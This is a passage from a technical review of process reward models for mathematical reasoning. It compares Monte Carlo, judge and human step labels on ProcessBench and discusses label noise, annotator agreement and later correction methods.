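F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, so it stays close to the lower one. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B located 42.5% of the errors but passed only 7.8% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 13.1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every correct solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8. The overall score is the unweighted average of the four F1 scores, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 in each of the other three sets.

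The other PRMs in the comparison predicted whether each step was right or wrong, but Skywork's gave each step a number, so the Qwen team had to choose a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. It picked the threshold that produced the highest F1 score on GSM8K and used it for all four sets. This gives Skywork a slight advantage on GSM8K, where the team used the test labels to choose the threshold, and may put it at a disadvantage on the other sets. Using the best threshold for each set makes only a small difference, raising the 7B model's score from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and its average from 42.1 to 43.9.

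A PRM is also less likely to pass a correct solution when the solution is long, because a single false alarm is enough to fail it. A PRM that wrongly flags one correct step in ten, independently each time, will pass about 59% of correct five-step solutions but only 39% of nine-step ones. Skywork's PRM passed 82.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, and this corresponds to a false alarm on about 4% of steps. At the same rate it would have passed about 73% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. It passed 31.9%, which corresponds to a false alarm on about 12% of steps. Length explains part of the drop, but the model also judged individual steps much less accurately on hard problems.

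### The results of December 2024

The scores below show how well PRMs performed when Qwen began to question its training labels. They are now out of date. Within a month Qwen's own PRMs had overtaken every open model in the table, and all of the critic models have much stronger successors.

| Checker | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
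| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as critic | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, as critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, as critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, as critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Every checker did worse on the olympiad-level sets than on GSM8K, but Skywork's PRM fell furthest. On GSM8K, it scored higher than the PRM trained on human labels, but on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH it scored less than half as high. The PRM trained on human labels located only 35.7% of the errors in the OlympiadBench solutions but passed 87.3% of the correct solutions. Skywork's PRM missed more errors and also rejected most of the correct solutions.

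Both PRMs began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which averages only 19.9 when prompted as a critic. Training on step labels therefore improved both greatly, though the best general models still scored higher. Critic models have an advantage because they can reason before they answer, while a PRM of this type has to produce its score in a single pass. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Qwen, found the error in the cosine solution by trying the formula on an angle of 30°.

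However, the team scored each open critic model on the majority vote of eight answers, while GPT-4o and o1-mini answered only once. Voting made little difference for most of the large models. With a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct drops from 61.2 to 58.5, but QwQ-32B-Preview drops from 71.5 to 49.1, well below GPT-4o's 61.9. The team's conclusion that QwQ had become competitive with GPT-4o as a critic therefore depends on giving it eight attempts.

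The Qwen team took the weak results of the outside PRMs as evidence against Monte Carlo labels. It argued that faulty reasoning can still reach a right answer, and that labels which depend on one completion model may not carry over to solutions by other models. Both reasons are plausible, but the table cannot confirm them. Skywork never disclosed its labels, and the PRMs that certainly used sampled continuations differ from the PRM800K model in many ways besides their labels, including the model they started from. Testing the explanation required holding everything but the labels fixed, which Zhang and colleagues tried to do the following month.

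### How reliable the labels are

The agreement figures in *ProcessBench* show how difficult the annotators found their task. Among solutions kept and labelled correct, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% for GSM8K and 80.1% for Omni-MATH. Among those labelled faulty, they agreed on 66.7% and 47.8%, and about a quarter of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions needed all five annotators before three agreed. These percentages exclude solutions on which no three annotators agreed. With those included, the first three annotators gave the same label to only about 46% of all the solutions they read.

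People agree much more easily on whether a solution contains an error than on where the error is. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% when choices one step apart counted as agreement. On faulty solutions, *ProcessBench* gives a checker credit only for naming the exact step, so the checker gets none for naming a neighbouring step that a competent person might also have chosen.

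Requiring three matching labels removes many of these doubtful cases, but the Qwen team acknowledged that the discarded solutions may come from especially hard problems. A checker's score on the olympiad-level sets is therefore probably higher than it would be on a random sample of solutions to such problems. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a later test set for logical and scientific reasoning, handled disagreement differently. Its annotators had to explain each error they marked. When their labels conflicted, they read one another's explanations and either accepted them or argued against them. This can produce the right label even when two of three annotators first overlooked a subtle mistake, but it also lets a persuasive annotator win over the others.

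The Qwen team warned that some error locations may be wrong, particularly for olympiad-level problems. No one appears to have published an independent check of the step labels, but researchers have audited two of the collections that supplied the problems. *KisMATH* (2025) examined 1,000 GSM8K test problems and found 11 with a wrong reference answer and 9 that were ambiguous. It closely checked only the problems where OpenAI's o3 model disagreed with the answer key, so it could have missed others. A fault rate of 2% would hardly affect a comparison between two PRMs. It could distort the finding that 3.5% of right-answer solutions on GSM8K are faulty, which rests on seven solutions.

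Omni-MATH needed far more correction. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised the whole collection by hand in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*. According to the page for the revised dataset, *Omni-MATH-2* (2026), they edited 647 problems, or 14.6%. They tagged another 5.6% as unsuitable for checking by final answer, for example because the problem relied on an image, asked for a proof, or had no reference answer. An edit doesn't necessarily mean the answer was wrong, and nobody has reported how many of the edited problems are in *ProcessBench*.

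A defective problem can mislead annotators even when they have the reference solution. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct solution is treated as having a wrong final answer. The Qwen team's rule discards that solution if the annotators find no error, but an annotator who trusts the reference will keep looking until some step seems wrong. Such labeling errors would not explain the 28-point gap on OlympiadBench between Skywork's PRM and the one trained on PRM800K. They matter more when comparing high-scoring checkers, which differ by only a few points.

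### Old writers and short solutions

The solutions in *ProcessBench* are much shorter than the reasoning current models often produce. They average between five and nine steps, and even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions only 7.5% have 15 steps or more. Current models may also write down a false line, notice it and go back. Whether that line counts as the "first error" depends on the definition. Yeadon and colleagues decided that trying an approach and abandoning it is not an error, but that a false claim made along the way is. This issue caused the most disagreement among their annotators. The list of error types in *ProcessBench* doesn't include abandoned attempts.

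Pandit and colleagues rated the models that wrote the *ProcessBench* solutions as weak to medium, and classed only 10.3% of its problems as open-ended, with no single short answer to check. In their own set, 78.5% of problems are open-ended, and the solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. At finding the first error, Qwen's 72B PRM scores 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on their set. A high *ProcessBench* score is therefore good evidence that a model can find mistakes in short solutions by 2024 models, but much weaker evidence that it can find the mistakes of recent models.

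Qwen's PRMs also had an advantage because Qwen models wrote 69% of the test solutions. Two of those models, Qwen2.5-Math 7B and 72B, wrote 23% and also helped write the solutions on which Qwen trained its PRMs. The test also separates steps with blank lines, as Qwen does, so Skywork's PRM may have lost points because it had to judge unfamiliar, longer steps. That can't be the main reason for its low average, since it did well on the GSM8K solutions, which have the same format.

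## Experiments that change only the source of the labels

Zhang and colleagues began to doubt Monte Carlo labels after getting disappointing results with them. They had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on their full collection of three to four million solutions, all labelled this way. The resulting PRM scored 40.2 on *ProcessBench*, while one trained on PRM800K, a smaller set labelled by humans, scored 56.5. Because the two sets contain different solutions, the team next compared training sets that differed only in their labels.

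### The same 860,000 solutions with two kinds of label

The team labelled 860,000 solutions by Qwen's older mathematics models, Qwen2-Math-Instruct, twice. For the Monte Carlo labels, the newer Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models wrote eight continuations per step, and the team applied the lenient rule. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied the judge labels. The team trained one PRM on each set of labels and one on each of two public sets, PRM800K and Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels. The table gives the four PRMs' F1 scores on *ProcessBench*.

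| Source of the labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's solutions | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge, the same solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

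When trained on the same 860,000 solutions, the model with judge labels scored 6.4 points higher on average than the model with Monte Carlo labels, but which model did better depended on the difficulty of the problems. The Monte Carlo model was 13 points ahead on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, slightly behind on MATH, and 16 to 20 points behind on the two olympiad-level sets.

The two PRMs also fail in different ways.

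| Test set | Errors located, Monte Carlo | Errors located, judge | Correct solutions passed, Monte Carlo | Correct solutions passed, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.3% | 44.0% | 91.2% | 99.0% |
| MATH | 35.2% | 33.5% | 71.9% | 94.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 12.7% | 24.7% | 41.3% | 97.1% |
| Omni-MATH | 12.1% | 22.3% | 54.4% | 95.4% |

The PRM trained on judge labels almost never rejects a correct solution, but it misses about three quarters of the errors in olympiad-level solutions. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels finds even fewer of those errors and also rejects most of the correct OlympiadBench solutions. It gives the right verdict on about 224 of the 1,000 OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 492 for the PRM trained on judge labels and 339 for simply approving every solution.

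OlympiadBench solutions are longer than GSM8K solutions, but as with Skywork's PRM, this explains only a small part of the lower pass rate on OlympiadBench. The 91.2% pass rate on GSM8K corresponds to false alarms on about 2% of correct steps, and the 41.3% pass rate on OlympiadBench corresponds to false alarms on about 10%. The PRM trained on judge labels raises false alarms on about 0.3% of correct steps on OlympiadBench.

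### How continuations mislabel a step

The bus problem showed how a completion model can repair a mistake and so hide it, and how it can fail after a correct step. Both errors follow from one formula. If each continuation from a step reaches the known answer with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that all eight fail, and that the step counts as wrong, is

$$(1-p)^8$$

| Chance that one continuation succeeds | Chance that the step counts as wrong |
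|---|---|
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

The second column is the chance that a step is labelled faulty, which is a mistake only if the step is correct. Perfect labels would require a completion model that always succeeds after correct steps and never after faulty ones. But models that are better at finishing a correct solution are usually better at repairing a faulty one too. If a stronger model raises the success rate from 5% to 20% after both kinds of step, the share of correct steps it mislabels falls from 66% to 17%, but the share of faulty steps it misses rises from 34% to 83%.

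The risk also builds up over a solution. On a hard problem, the completion model may succeed only 20% of the time from each of the first three steps, even though all three are correct. The chance that at least one of them is labeled as a mistake is then about 42%. Because Zhang and colleagues dropped all steps after the first labeled mistake, the PRM is trained to treat a correct step as a mistake and is not trained on the correct steps that followed.

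Ding and colleagues looked for both errors by labelling the *ProcessBench* solutions with continuations and comparing these labels with the human ones. They used four completion models, and sampled 16 solutions to each problem from each model to measure how often it could solve the problem from scratch. Labels that put the first error too early were concentrated on problems that the completion model rarely solved. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, labels that put it too late were concentrated on problems that the model usually solved, which fits the idea that it was repairing mistakes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at maths, the late labels were spread more evenly. On problems that a model usually solved, most labels were at or near the correct step, and the others tended to be a little late.

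A larger completion model therefore does not necessarily improve the labels, and Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) found no gain from one in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They relabelled steps from the PRM800K test set using continuations from seven Qwen models, and the resulting hard labels matched the human ones on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 66.5%. The 86% agreement that Wang and colleagues reported for Math-Shepherd came from grade-school problems, where a capable model seldom fails after a correct step.

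In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size on the same examples, then used both as completion models to label 1,000 solutions. The hard labels matched on only 79% of steps, and less often in longer solutions. A step's correctness doesn't depend on which model continues it, so one of the two labels must be wrong on the remaining 21%.

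### The argument that Monte Carlo labels train a value model

Zhang and colleagues trace these errors to the difference between a PRM and a value model. They argue that a team that trains a model on Monte Carlo labels gets a value model and then uses it to judge individual steps.

A value model and a PRM can give the same step very different scores and both be correct. Suppose that the first step of an olympiad problem is correct, but the completion model can finish the problem from there only 5% of the time. A perfect value model would score the step 0.05, and a perfect PRM would score it 1. *ProcessBench* counts only the second score as correct.

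Hard labels don't remove the mismatch, although they look more like judgments of correctness. A PRM that learned them perfectly would predict the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, which reaches one half when *p* is about 8%. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the PRM would in effect be a value model with a cut-off of about 8%, rejecting every correct step from which the completion model succeeds less often than that and passing every faulty step from which it succeeds more often.

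The PRM trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels fits this account. It rejects 9% of the correct solutions on GSM8K, 28% on MATH and 59% on OlympiadBench, as though it were predicting failure on problems that are hard to finish. The Math-Shepherd PRM fits less well. It was also trained on Monte Carlo labels, yet it accepts 93.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and locates only 7.4% of the errors. Its training data contains only GSM8K and MATH problems, so it may never have learned to predict failure on olympiad problems. That explanation would be compatible with Qwen's account, but nobody has tested it.

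Other researchers have widely adopted the distinction. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) repeats that Math-Shepherd's labelling amounts to training a value model, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, treats correctness and value as separate bases for step rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues write that labels derived from final answers can only complement labels for the correctness of a step. Some researchers deliberately combine the two. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds a discounted reward for a correct final answer to the reward for the step itself, and trains a single model to predict the average of this sum over several continuations.

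Even if the distinction is right, it may not explain the low scores. If Monte Carlo labels did badly simply because they measure prospects, other labels that measure prospects should do just as badly. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) partly test this in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*. They labelled the same 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions in several ways, none of which used a judge, and trained a small PRM based on Qwen3-4B-Base on each set of labels.

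| What the label measures | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations that succeed | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 27.7 |
| That share, plus the change in a second model's success rate at this step | 51.8 | 43.8 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 36.6 |
| Shift in a model's belief from wrong answers to the correct one | 49.4 | 39.6 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 34.6 |
| Random values after the first step | 21.7 | 24.9 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 18.7 |

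In the bus problem, the success rate drops from 0.75 to 0.25 at step 2. A label that includes this drop penalizes the faulty step even though some continuations recover from it. A model can also compute its shift in belief from the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, without writing any continuations. Neither method checks the reasoning, but both beat plain Monte Carlo labels by 7 to 9 points. So at least part of the weakness of Monte Carlo labels comes from using the raw success rate, which mixes the quality of a step with the difficulty of the problem.

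The experiment is small, and even the better labels give poor results on olympiad problems. It also contradicts Qwen's results on GSM8K, the only set where plain Monte Carlo labels did best in Qwen's comparison. Here they did worse than both alternatives. Lee and colleagues took success rates from a different completion model and used less than a tenth as many solutions, so Monte Carlo labels may need a larger training set or a stronger completion model to do well even on easy problems.

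### Tests of filtering, soft labels and the threshold

Zhang and colleagues next applied consensus filtering to the 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on the 40% that remained did much better on *ProcessBench* than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge labels. The three PRMs performed almost equally in Best-of-8.

The team presents this as a gain in efficiency. Training on 40% of the data does take less compute, but labelling doesn't, because the filter needs both kinds of label for all 860,000 solutions. Every solution that passes the filter keeps the judge's label, so the filtered set is a subset of the judge's labels. A random 40% of those labels might have worked as well, but the published comparison doesn't include that control.

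The larger runs are stronger evidence for filtering. Without it, the average F1 was 40.1 with 860,000 solutions and 40.2 with more than three million. GSM8K improved by three points, while MATH and OlympiadBench each fell by 1.5. Filtering reduced the three million solutions to 1.5 million, and the scores rose. Ding and colleagues list the released 7B PRM, which scores 73.5, as trained on 1.5 million samples. If so, the score rose by more than 25 points from the smaller filtered set to the larger one. The larger collection also included solutions by Qwen's newer models, so size may not explain the whole gain. The team also gives no result for judge labels alone at this scale, so it is unclear how much the continuations contributed.

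The team compared hard and soft labels on the same three million solutions. Before filtering, the two performed about the same, and in the first large run both gave an average of 40.2. After filtering, hard labels were far better on both *ProcessBench* and Best-of-8. The team attributes the weaker results of soft labels to the blurred line between right and wrong steps and to the noise in an estimate from eight continuations. It suspects that using more continuations would not improve results enough to justify the extra computation.

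This test bears on the main question because, after filtering, the continuations and the judge agree about the first error, so the hard Monte Carlo labels are identical to the judge labels. The test therefore compares verdicts that a judge has confirmed (the hard labels) with raw success rates (the soft labels). Models trained on the verdicts performed better, as Qwen's account of value models predicts. The design is flawed, though, because the team changed the loss along with the labels, using cross-entropy for hard labels and mean squared error for soft ones.

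Others have kept using soft labels. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, start with six continuations per step and add more, up to 32, where the estimate is still uncertain. They train on the fraction of continuations that succeed, using cross-entropy loss. They argue that a label near 0.5 pushes the model only weakly, which is appropriate when the evidence is unclear. Taking more samples addresses the complaint that eight are too few, but it can't help with a correct step on a hard problem, where it only makes the estimate of a low success rate more precise.

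The objection about value models does not apply to soft labels that come from judges. *AURORA* (2025) asked a judge to check steps with several different prompts, and averaging the verdicts produced more accurate labels than taking a majority vote. A label of 0.75 there means that most of the verdicts favoured the step. It reflects uncertainty about whether the step is correct, not how hard the rest of the problem is. Qwen's finding against soft labels should therefore be read as applying to success rates.

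Finally, the Qwen team varied how many of a step's eight continuations had to succeed for the step to count as right. It tried every threshold from one to seven on the three million solutions, and results got worse as the threshold rose.

The lenient rule lets repaired mistakes through, but a stricter rule rejects more correct steps. Requiring two successes would catch the error in step 2 of the bus problem about 37% of the time instead of 10%. It would also mislabel a correct step with a 20% success rate about half the time, instead of 17%. Stricter rules did worse in Qwen's data, apparently because rejecting correct steps was more harmful than accepting wrong ones, which is consistent with the false alarms on OlympiadBench. With a completion model that solved nearly all the training problems, correct steps would rarely fail and a stricter rule might do better.

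### What the comparison isolates

Only the 6.4-point gap between Monte Carlo and judge labels comes from a comparison that held the solutions fixed. It is smaller than the 11.2-point gap between the two PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. The training sets for those two PRMs differ in their problems, the models that wrote and continued the solutions, and their size, so these choices can matter at least as much as the source of the labels. Zhang and colleagues cite the 11.2-point gap as evidence that more Monte Carlo data helps, but their own run on more than three million solutions is evidence against that.

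The 10-point lead of human labels over judge labels is even harder to interpret. PRM800K contains only MATH problems, its solutions come from OpenAI's models, and Lightman and colleagues sought out wrong solutions that their PRM scored highly. Such solutions may teach a model more about errors than ordinary ones, whoever labels them. The dataset sizes are also hard to compare, because the Qwen team counts 264,000 samples in PRM800K, which has 75,000 solutions. The result does show that training on human-labelled MATH solutions carries over to olympiad problems. To tell whether the labels themselves caused the lead, researchers would need to have people label a share of Qwen's 860,000 solutions, or have a judge and a completion model relabel PRM800K.

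The fixed-solution comparison is also limited, because it tests only one judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. That model scores 61.2 on *ProcessBench* as a critic, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 32.6 and would presumably have produced much worse labels. Yang and colleagues had people check the step labels of three judges, counting a label as accurate only if the stated reason was also sound. GPT-4o was accurate 66.8% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 72.6% and OpenAI's o1 96.3%. A judge that gets about a third of the steps wrong might have no advantage over continuations.

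Better judges soon became available. According to *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025), the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B score 83.5 and 83.7 on *ProcessBench*, above both of Qwen's released PRMs. If Zhang and colleagues had used one of these models as the judge, the gap in favour of judge labels would probably have been wider.

Ding and colleagues raise the related objection that training on labels from a large judge is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a bigger one, so they leave Qwen's PRMs out of their direct comparisons. Whether the benefit comes from the labelling method or the judge's size doesn't matter much to a team that has a strong judge, but a team without one needs to know how good Monte Carlo labels can become by themselves.

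Imitation can't be the whole explanation, however. The PRM trained on all of the judge's labels scored 46.5, well below the judge's 61.2, although voting over eight attempts accounts for part of the judge's score. On OlympiadBench, the judge located 38.7% of the errors and the PRM only 24.7%. But the released 7B PRM, trained on filtered labels, beat the judge by 12 points.

One likely reason is that the continuations added information the judge lacked. The judge's prompt contains the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, which Monte Carlo labelling uses. If the judge approves a solution whose final answer is wrong, the continuations will usually reveal the mistake, because no steps remain after the last one in which to correct it, and the filter then drops the solution. Monte Carlo labels were the weaker source when used alone, but they may still have been a useful check on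 the judge.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that a test becomes circular if the judge that supplied the training signal, or a related one, also grades the result. Qwen's comparison avoids this problem because people marked the error locations in *ProcessBench*.

### Repetitions by other teams

Yang and colleagues came closest to repeating this experiment, using longer solutions in which the model often corrects its own mistakes. They took eight solutions to each training problem, with nearly a million steps in total, and labelled the steps both by continuations and with a reasoning model as judge. The continuations alone took about 23,000 hours of computing on A100 GPUs. They then trained one PRM on each set of labels.

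Judge labels again produced the better PRM, although the team compared these two PRMs only by Best-of-N. With 64 solutions from a Qwen model to each of 500 MATH problems, the PRM trained on judge labels picked a correct answer 78.6% of the time, and the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did so 76.0% of the time. With solutions from a Llama model, the figures were 51.8% and 43.6%. The gap was larger for the Llama model at every number of candidates tested. Since a Qwen model had written and continued the training solutions, this supports the claim in *ProcessBench* that Monte Carlo labels generalize poorly to solutions by other models.

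The two sets of labels differed in more than their source. The judge could count a step after a mistake as right if it corrected the mistake or started a sound new approach. To measure the effect of this rule, Yang and colleagues also trained a PRM on the judge's labels only up to the first error. With the Qwen model's solutions, this PRM led the one trained on Monte Carlo labels by 1.2 to 2.0 points, or six to ten problems out of 500. The direction of Qwen's result was therefore the same with different solutions and a stronger judge, but the labels alone gave only a small benefit for choosing answers. In Qwen's own Best-of-8 test, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels had scored slightly higher.

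Xie and colleagues confirm that plain Monte Carlo labels work poorly on *ProcessBench*, though they had no matching set of judge labels for comparison. They trained a 7B PRM on 128,000 solutions by Qwen models, with eight continuations per step and the lenient rule. It averaged 30.4, with 48.7 on GSM8K and about 20 on each olympiad-level set. On OlympiadBench, it located 12.6% of the errors, almost the same share as the PRM trained on Qwen's 860,000 solutions, and passed 60.1% of the correct solutions.

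These low scores are for PRMs trained on labels taken directly from the continuations. Ding and colleagues corrected their labels for the strength of the completion model, without using a judge, and their PRM scored 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 of the PRM trained on human labels.

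## Later attempts to repair or replace Monte Carlo labels

The success rate of continuations from a step depends partly on the step and partly on the completion model's ability to solve the problem. If that ability causes most of the bad labels, removing its effect should fix Monte Carlo labels without a judge. Ding and colleagues tried this in September 2025. In 2026, some teams tried further repairs, and others used labels that need no continuations.

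### Dividing by the success rate on the whole problem

Ding and colleagues checked plain Monte Carlo labels against the human ones in *ProcessBench* and found that 56.2% put the first error in the wrong place with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completion model, and 51.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Whether a label was too early or too late depended largely on how hard the problem was for the model.

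The team therefore measures how often the completion model solves each problem from scratch and calls this rate "self-confidence", although it reflects the model's success and not its opinion of itself. For a problem *q* with the known answer *a*, the model writes *N* complete solutions, and

$$SC(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J(r_j, a)$$

where *J* is again 1 for a solution that ends in *a* and 0 otherwise. The team keeps only problems with a high rate. On those, it accepts every solution with the right final answer as correct throughout, and spends continuations only on solutions with a wrong answer. It works through each of these step by step and stops at the first step from which all eight continuations fail.

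The steps just before that point are the doubtful ones, because a capable model may have repaired a mistake there. For the failing step and the two steps before it, the label is the success rate from the step divided by the success rate on the problem, capped at 1:

$$\hat{y}_t = \min\left(\frac{\hat{c}_t}{SC(q)},\ 1\right)$$

Earlier steps keep the hard label "right". Suppose that the completion model solves the bus problem 80% of the time.

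| Step | Success rate from the step | Plain hard label | Corrected label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 12 pupils cycle | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | right |
| 2. 10 pupils walk | 0.25 | 1 | 0.31 | wrong |
| 3. 22 cycle or walk | 0.125 | 1 | 0.16 | dropped |
| 4. 18 take the bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | dropped |

A PRM that learned the corrected labels would place the first error at step 2, as a person does. The division also keeps correct steps from being labeled too low. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time and also succeeds 60% of the time from a correct step, the label is 1 instead of 0.6.

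However, dividing can't fix the label of a correct step if all eight continuations from it fail, since the label stays at zero. This is less likely on easier problems, so the choice of problems matters. At a success rate of 60%, all eight continuations fail less than once in a thousand times.

On the *ProcessBench* solutions, the whole procedure reduced the share of wrong labels from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model. Some of this improvement probably comes from leaving out hard problems, so the cleaner labels cover easier problems.

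### A narrow win over human labels

Ding and colleagues applied the method to the 7,500 training problems of MATH. A 1.5B Qwen model wrote and continued the solutions for the first 101,000 samples, and a 7B Qwen model and a 3B Llama model supplied another 97,000. All the labelling took about 375 GPU hours and used no large judge model. The PRMs below all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the scores are F1 on *ProcessBench*.

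| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected continuations, 101,000 samples | 73.8 | 61.7 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 56.8 |
| Corrected continuations, 197,000 samples | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 |
| Human, PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Continuations and judge, Qwen's released PRM | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

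The larger set of corrected labels beats the human labels by 2.6 points on average, but the grade-school problems account for all of that lead. On the other three test sets, the human labels average 52.5 and the corrected ones 51.8. The human labels lead by almost five points on OlympiadBench. There, the PRM trained on corrected labels locates 44.2% of the errors, compared with 35.7% for the PRM trained on human labels. However, it accepts only 47.8% of the correct solutions, compared with 87.3%.

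The PRM trained on Qwen's plain Monte Carlo labels had located 12.7% of those errors and passed 41.3% of the correct solutions. Correcting the labels seems to help far more with missed errors than with false alarms. Ding and colleagues also checked 60 *ProcessBench* errors by type, and their PRM caught 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones.

The human baseline was easy to improve. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) trained the same Qwen model on the same human labels but kept "neutral" as a separate grade instead of counting it as correct. They also used regression, which fits a number, instead of classification. Their model averaged 60.6, above the 59.1 for corrected continuations, and led on all three harder sets.

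That version passes only 56.0% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions and locates 48.4% of the errors. The same human judgments can therefore produce a PRM that tends to accept solutions or one that tends to reject them, depending on how a team trains it. A low pass rate on hard problems fits Qwen's argument that Monte Carlo labels produce a value model, but doesn't prove it.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports an independent rerun with less favourable results for the correction. The team applied it to the Math-Shepherd solutions, using an older 7B mathematics model to write the continuations. The resulting PRM, again based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, averaged 29.1, only 1.3 points more than a PRM trained on the uncorrected labels. The team describes relabelling the steps before each error but doesn't mention excluding problems that its completion model rarely solves. The rerun also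 used different solutions and a lower learning rate.

Ding and colleagues stress that the completion model must suit the difficulty of the problems, and the rerun suggests that this matters a great deal. The formula alone does not fix every set of Monte Carlo labels.

### Discounting continuations that repair the step

The text of a continuation often shows whether it built on a step or corrected it, which a success rate can't show. In January 2026, Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct check each successful continuation for a later step that explicitly revised the step under examination. If there was one, they counted the continuation as a failure. In the bus problem, both successes after step 2 would count as failures because they recompute the number of walkers, and the step would correctly be labeled "wrong".

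The judge's task here is more limited than in Qwen's method because it only has to detect a correction that is already written down, which is easier than finding the mistake unaided. That may be why a 7B judge did about as well as a 14B one. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completion model, the hard labels matched human labels on 69.3% of steps in the PRM800K test set, up from 66.5%.

The filter doesn't help with correct steps that the completion model fails to finish, so the team uses the PRM to correct those labels. It trains a first PRM on the filtered labels and uses it to score the same training steps. The team then replaces the label with the score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold, and trains again. It does this three times, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1. The idea is that a model trained on mostly correct labels will learn the general pattern, so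 a strong disagreement more often comes from a bad label than from a bad prediction. However, the PRM can also learn a systematic error in the labels, in which case its scores will agree with the wrong labels.

The team tested each stage on the same 128,000 solutions:

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | OlympiadBench, errors located | OlympiadBench, correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
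| Plain continuations | 30.4 | 12.6% | 60.1% |
| Repaired continuations discounted | 44.3 | 22.5% | 61.2% |
| The same, after three rounds of relabelling | 57.4 | 35.8% | 60.5% |

The middle F1 should probably be about 47, judging by the accuracies printed beside it. With either figure, the improvement over plain labels is large, and both stages contribute. Xie and colleagues say the relabelling fixes correct steps that carry a "wrong" label. On OlympiadBench, though, the share of correct solutions that pass hardly changes, and all of the gain comes from finding more errors. Dividing by self-confidence showed the same pattern.

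The final PRM remains 16 points behind Qwen's 73.5. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to the amount of data, because their scores were still rising at 128,000 solutions. That is possible, but they didn't test a larger set.

### Probabilities instead of continuations

Sampling is an expensive way to find out how a step changes a model's prospects. A language model also assigns a probability to any answer it is shown, and Lee and colleagues derived labels from these probabilities in April 2026. Their score compares the probabilities with and without the step *s*, for the known answer *A* and for *M* plausible wrong answers:

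$$\log\frac{p(A \mid q, s)}{p(A \mid q)} \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

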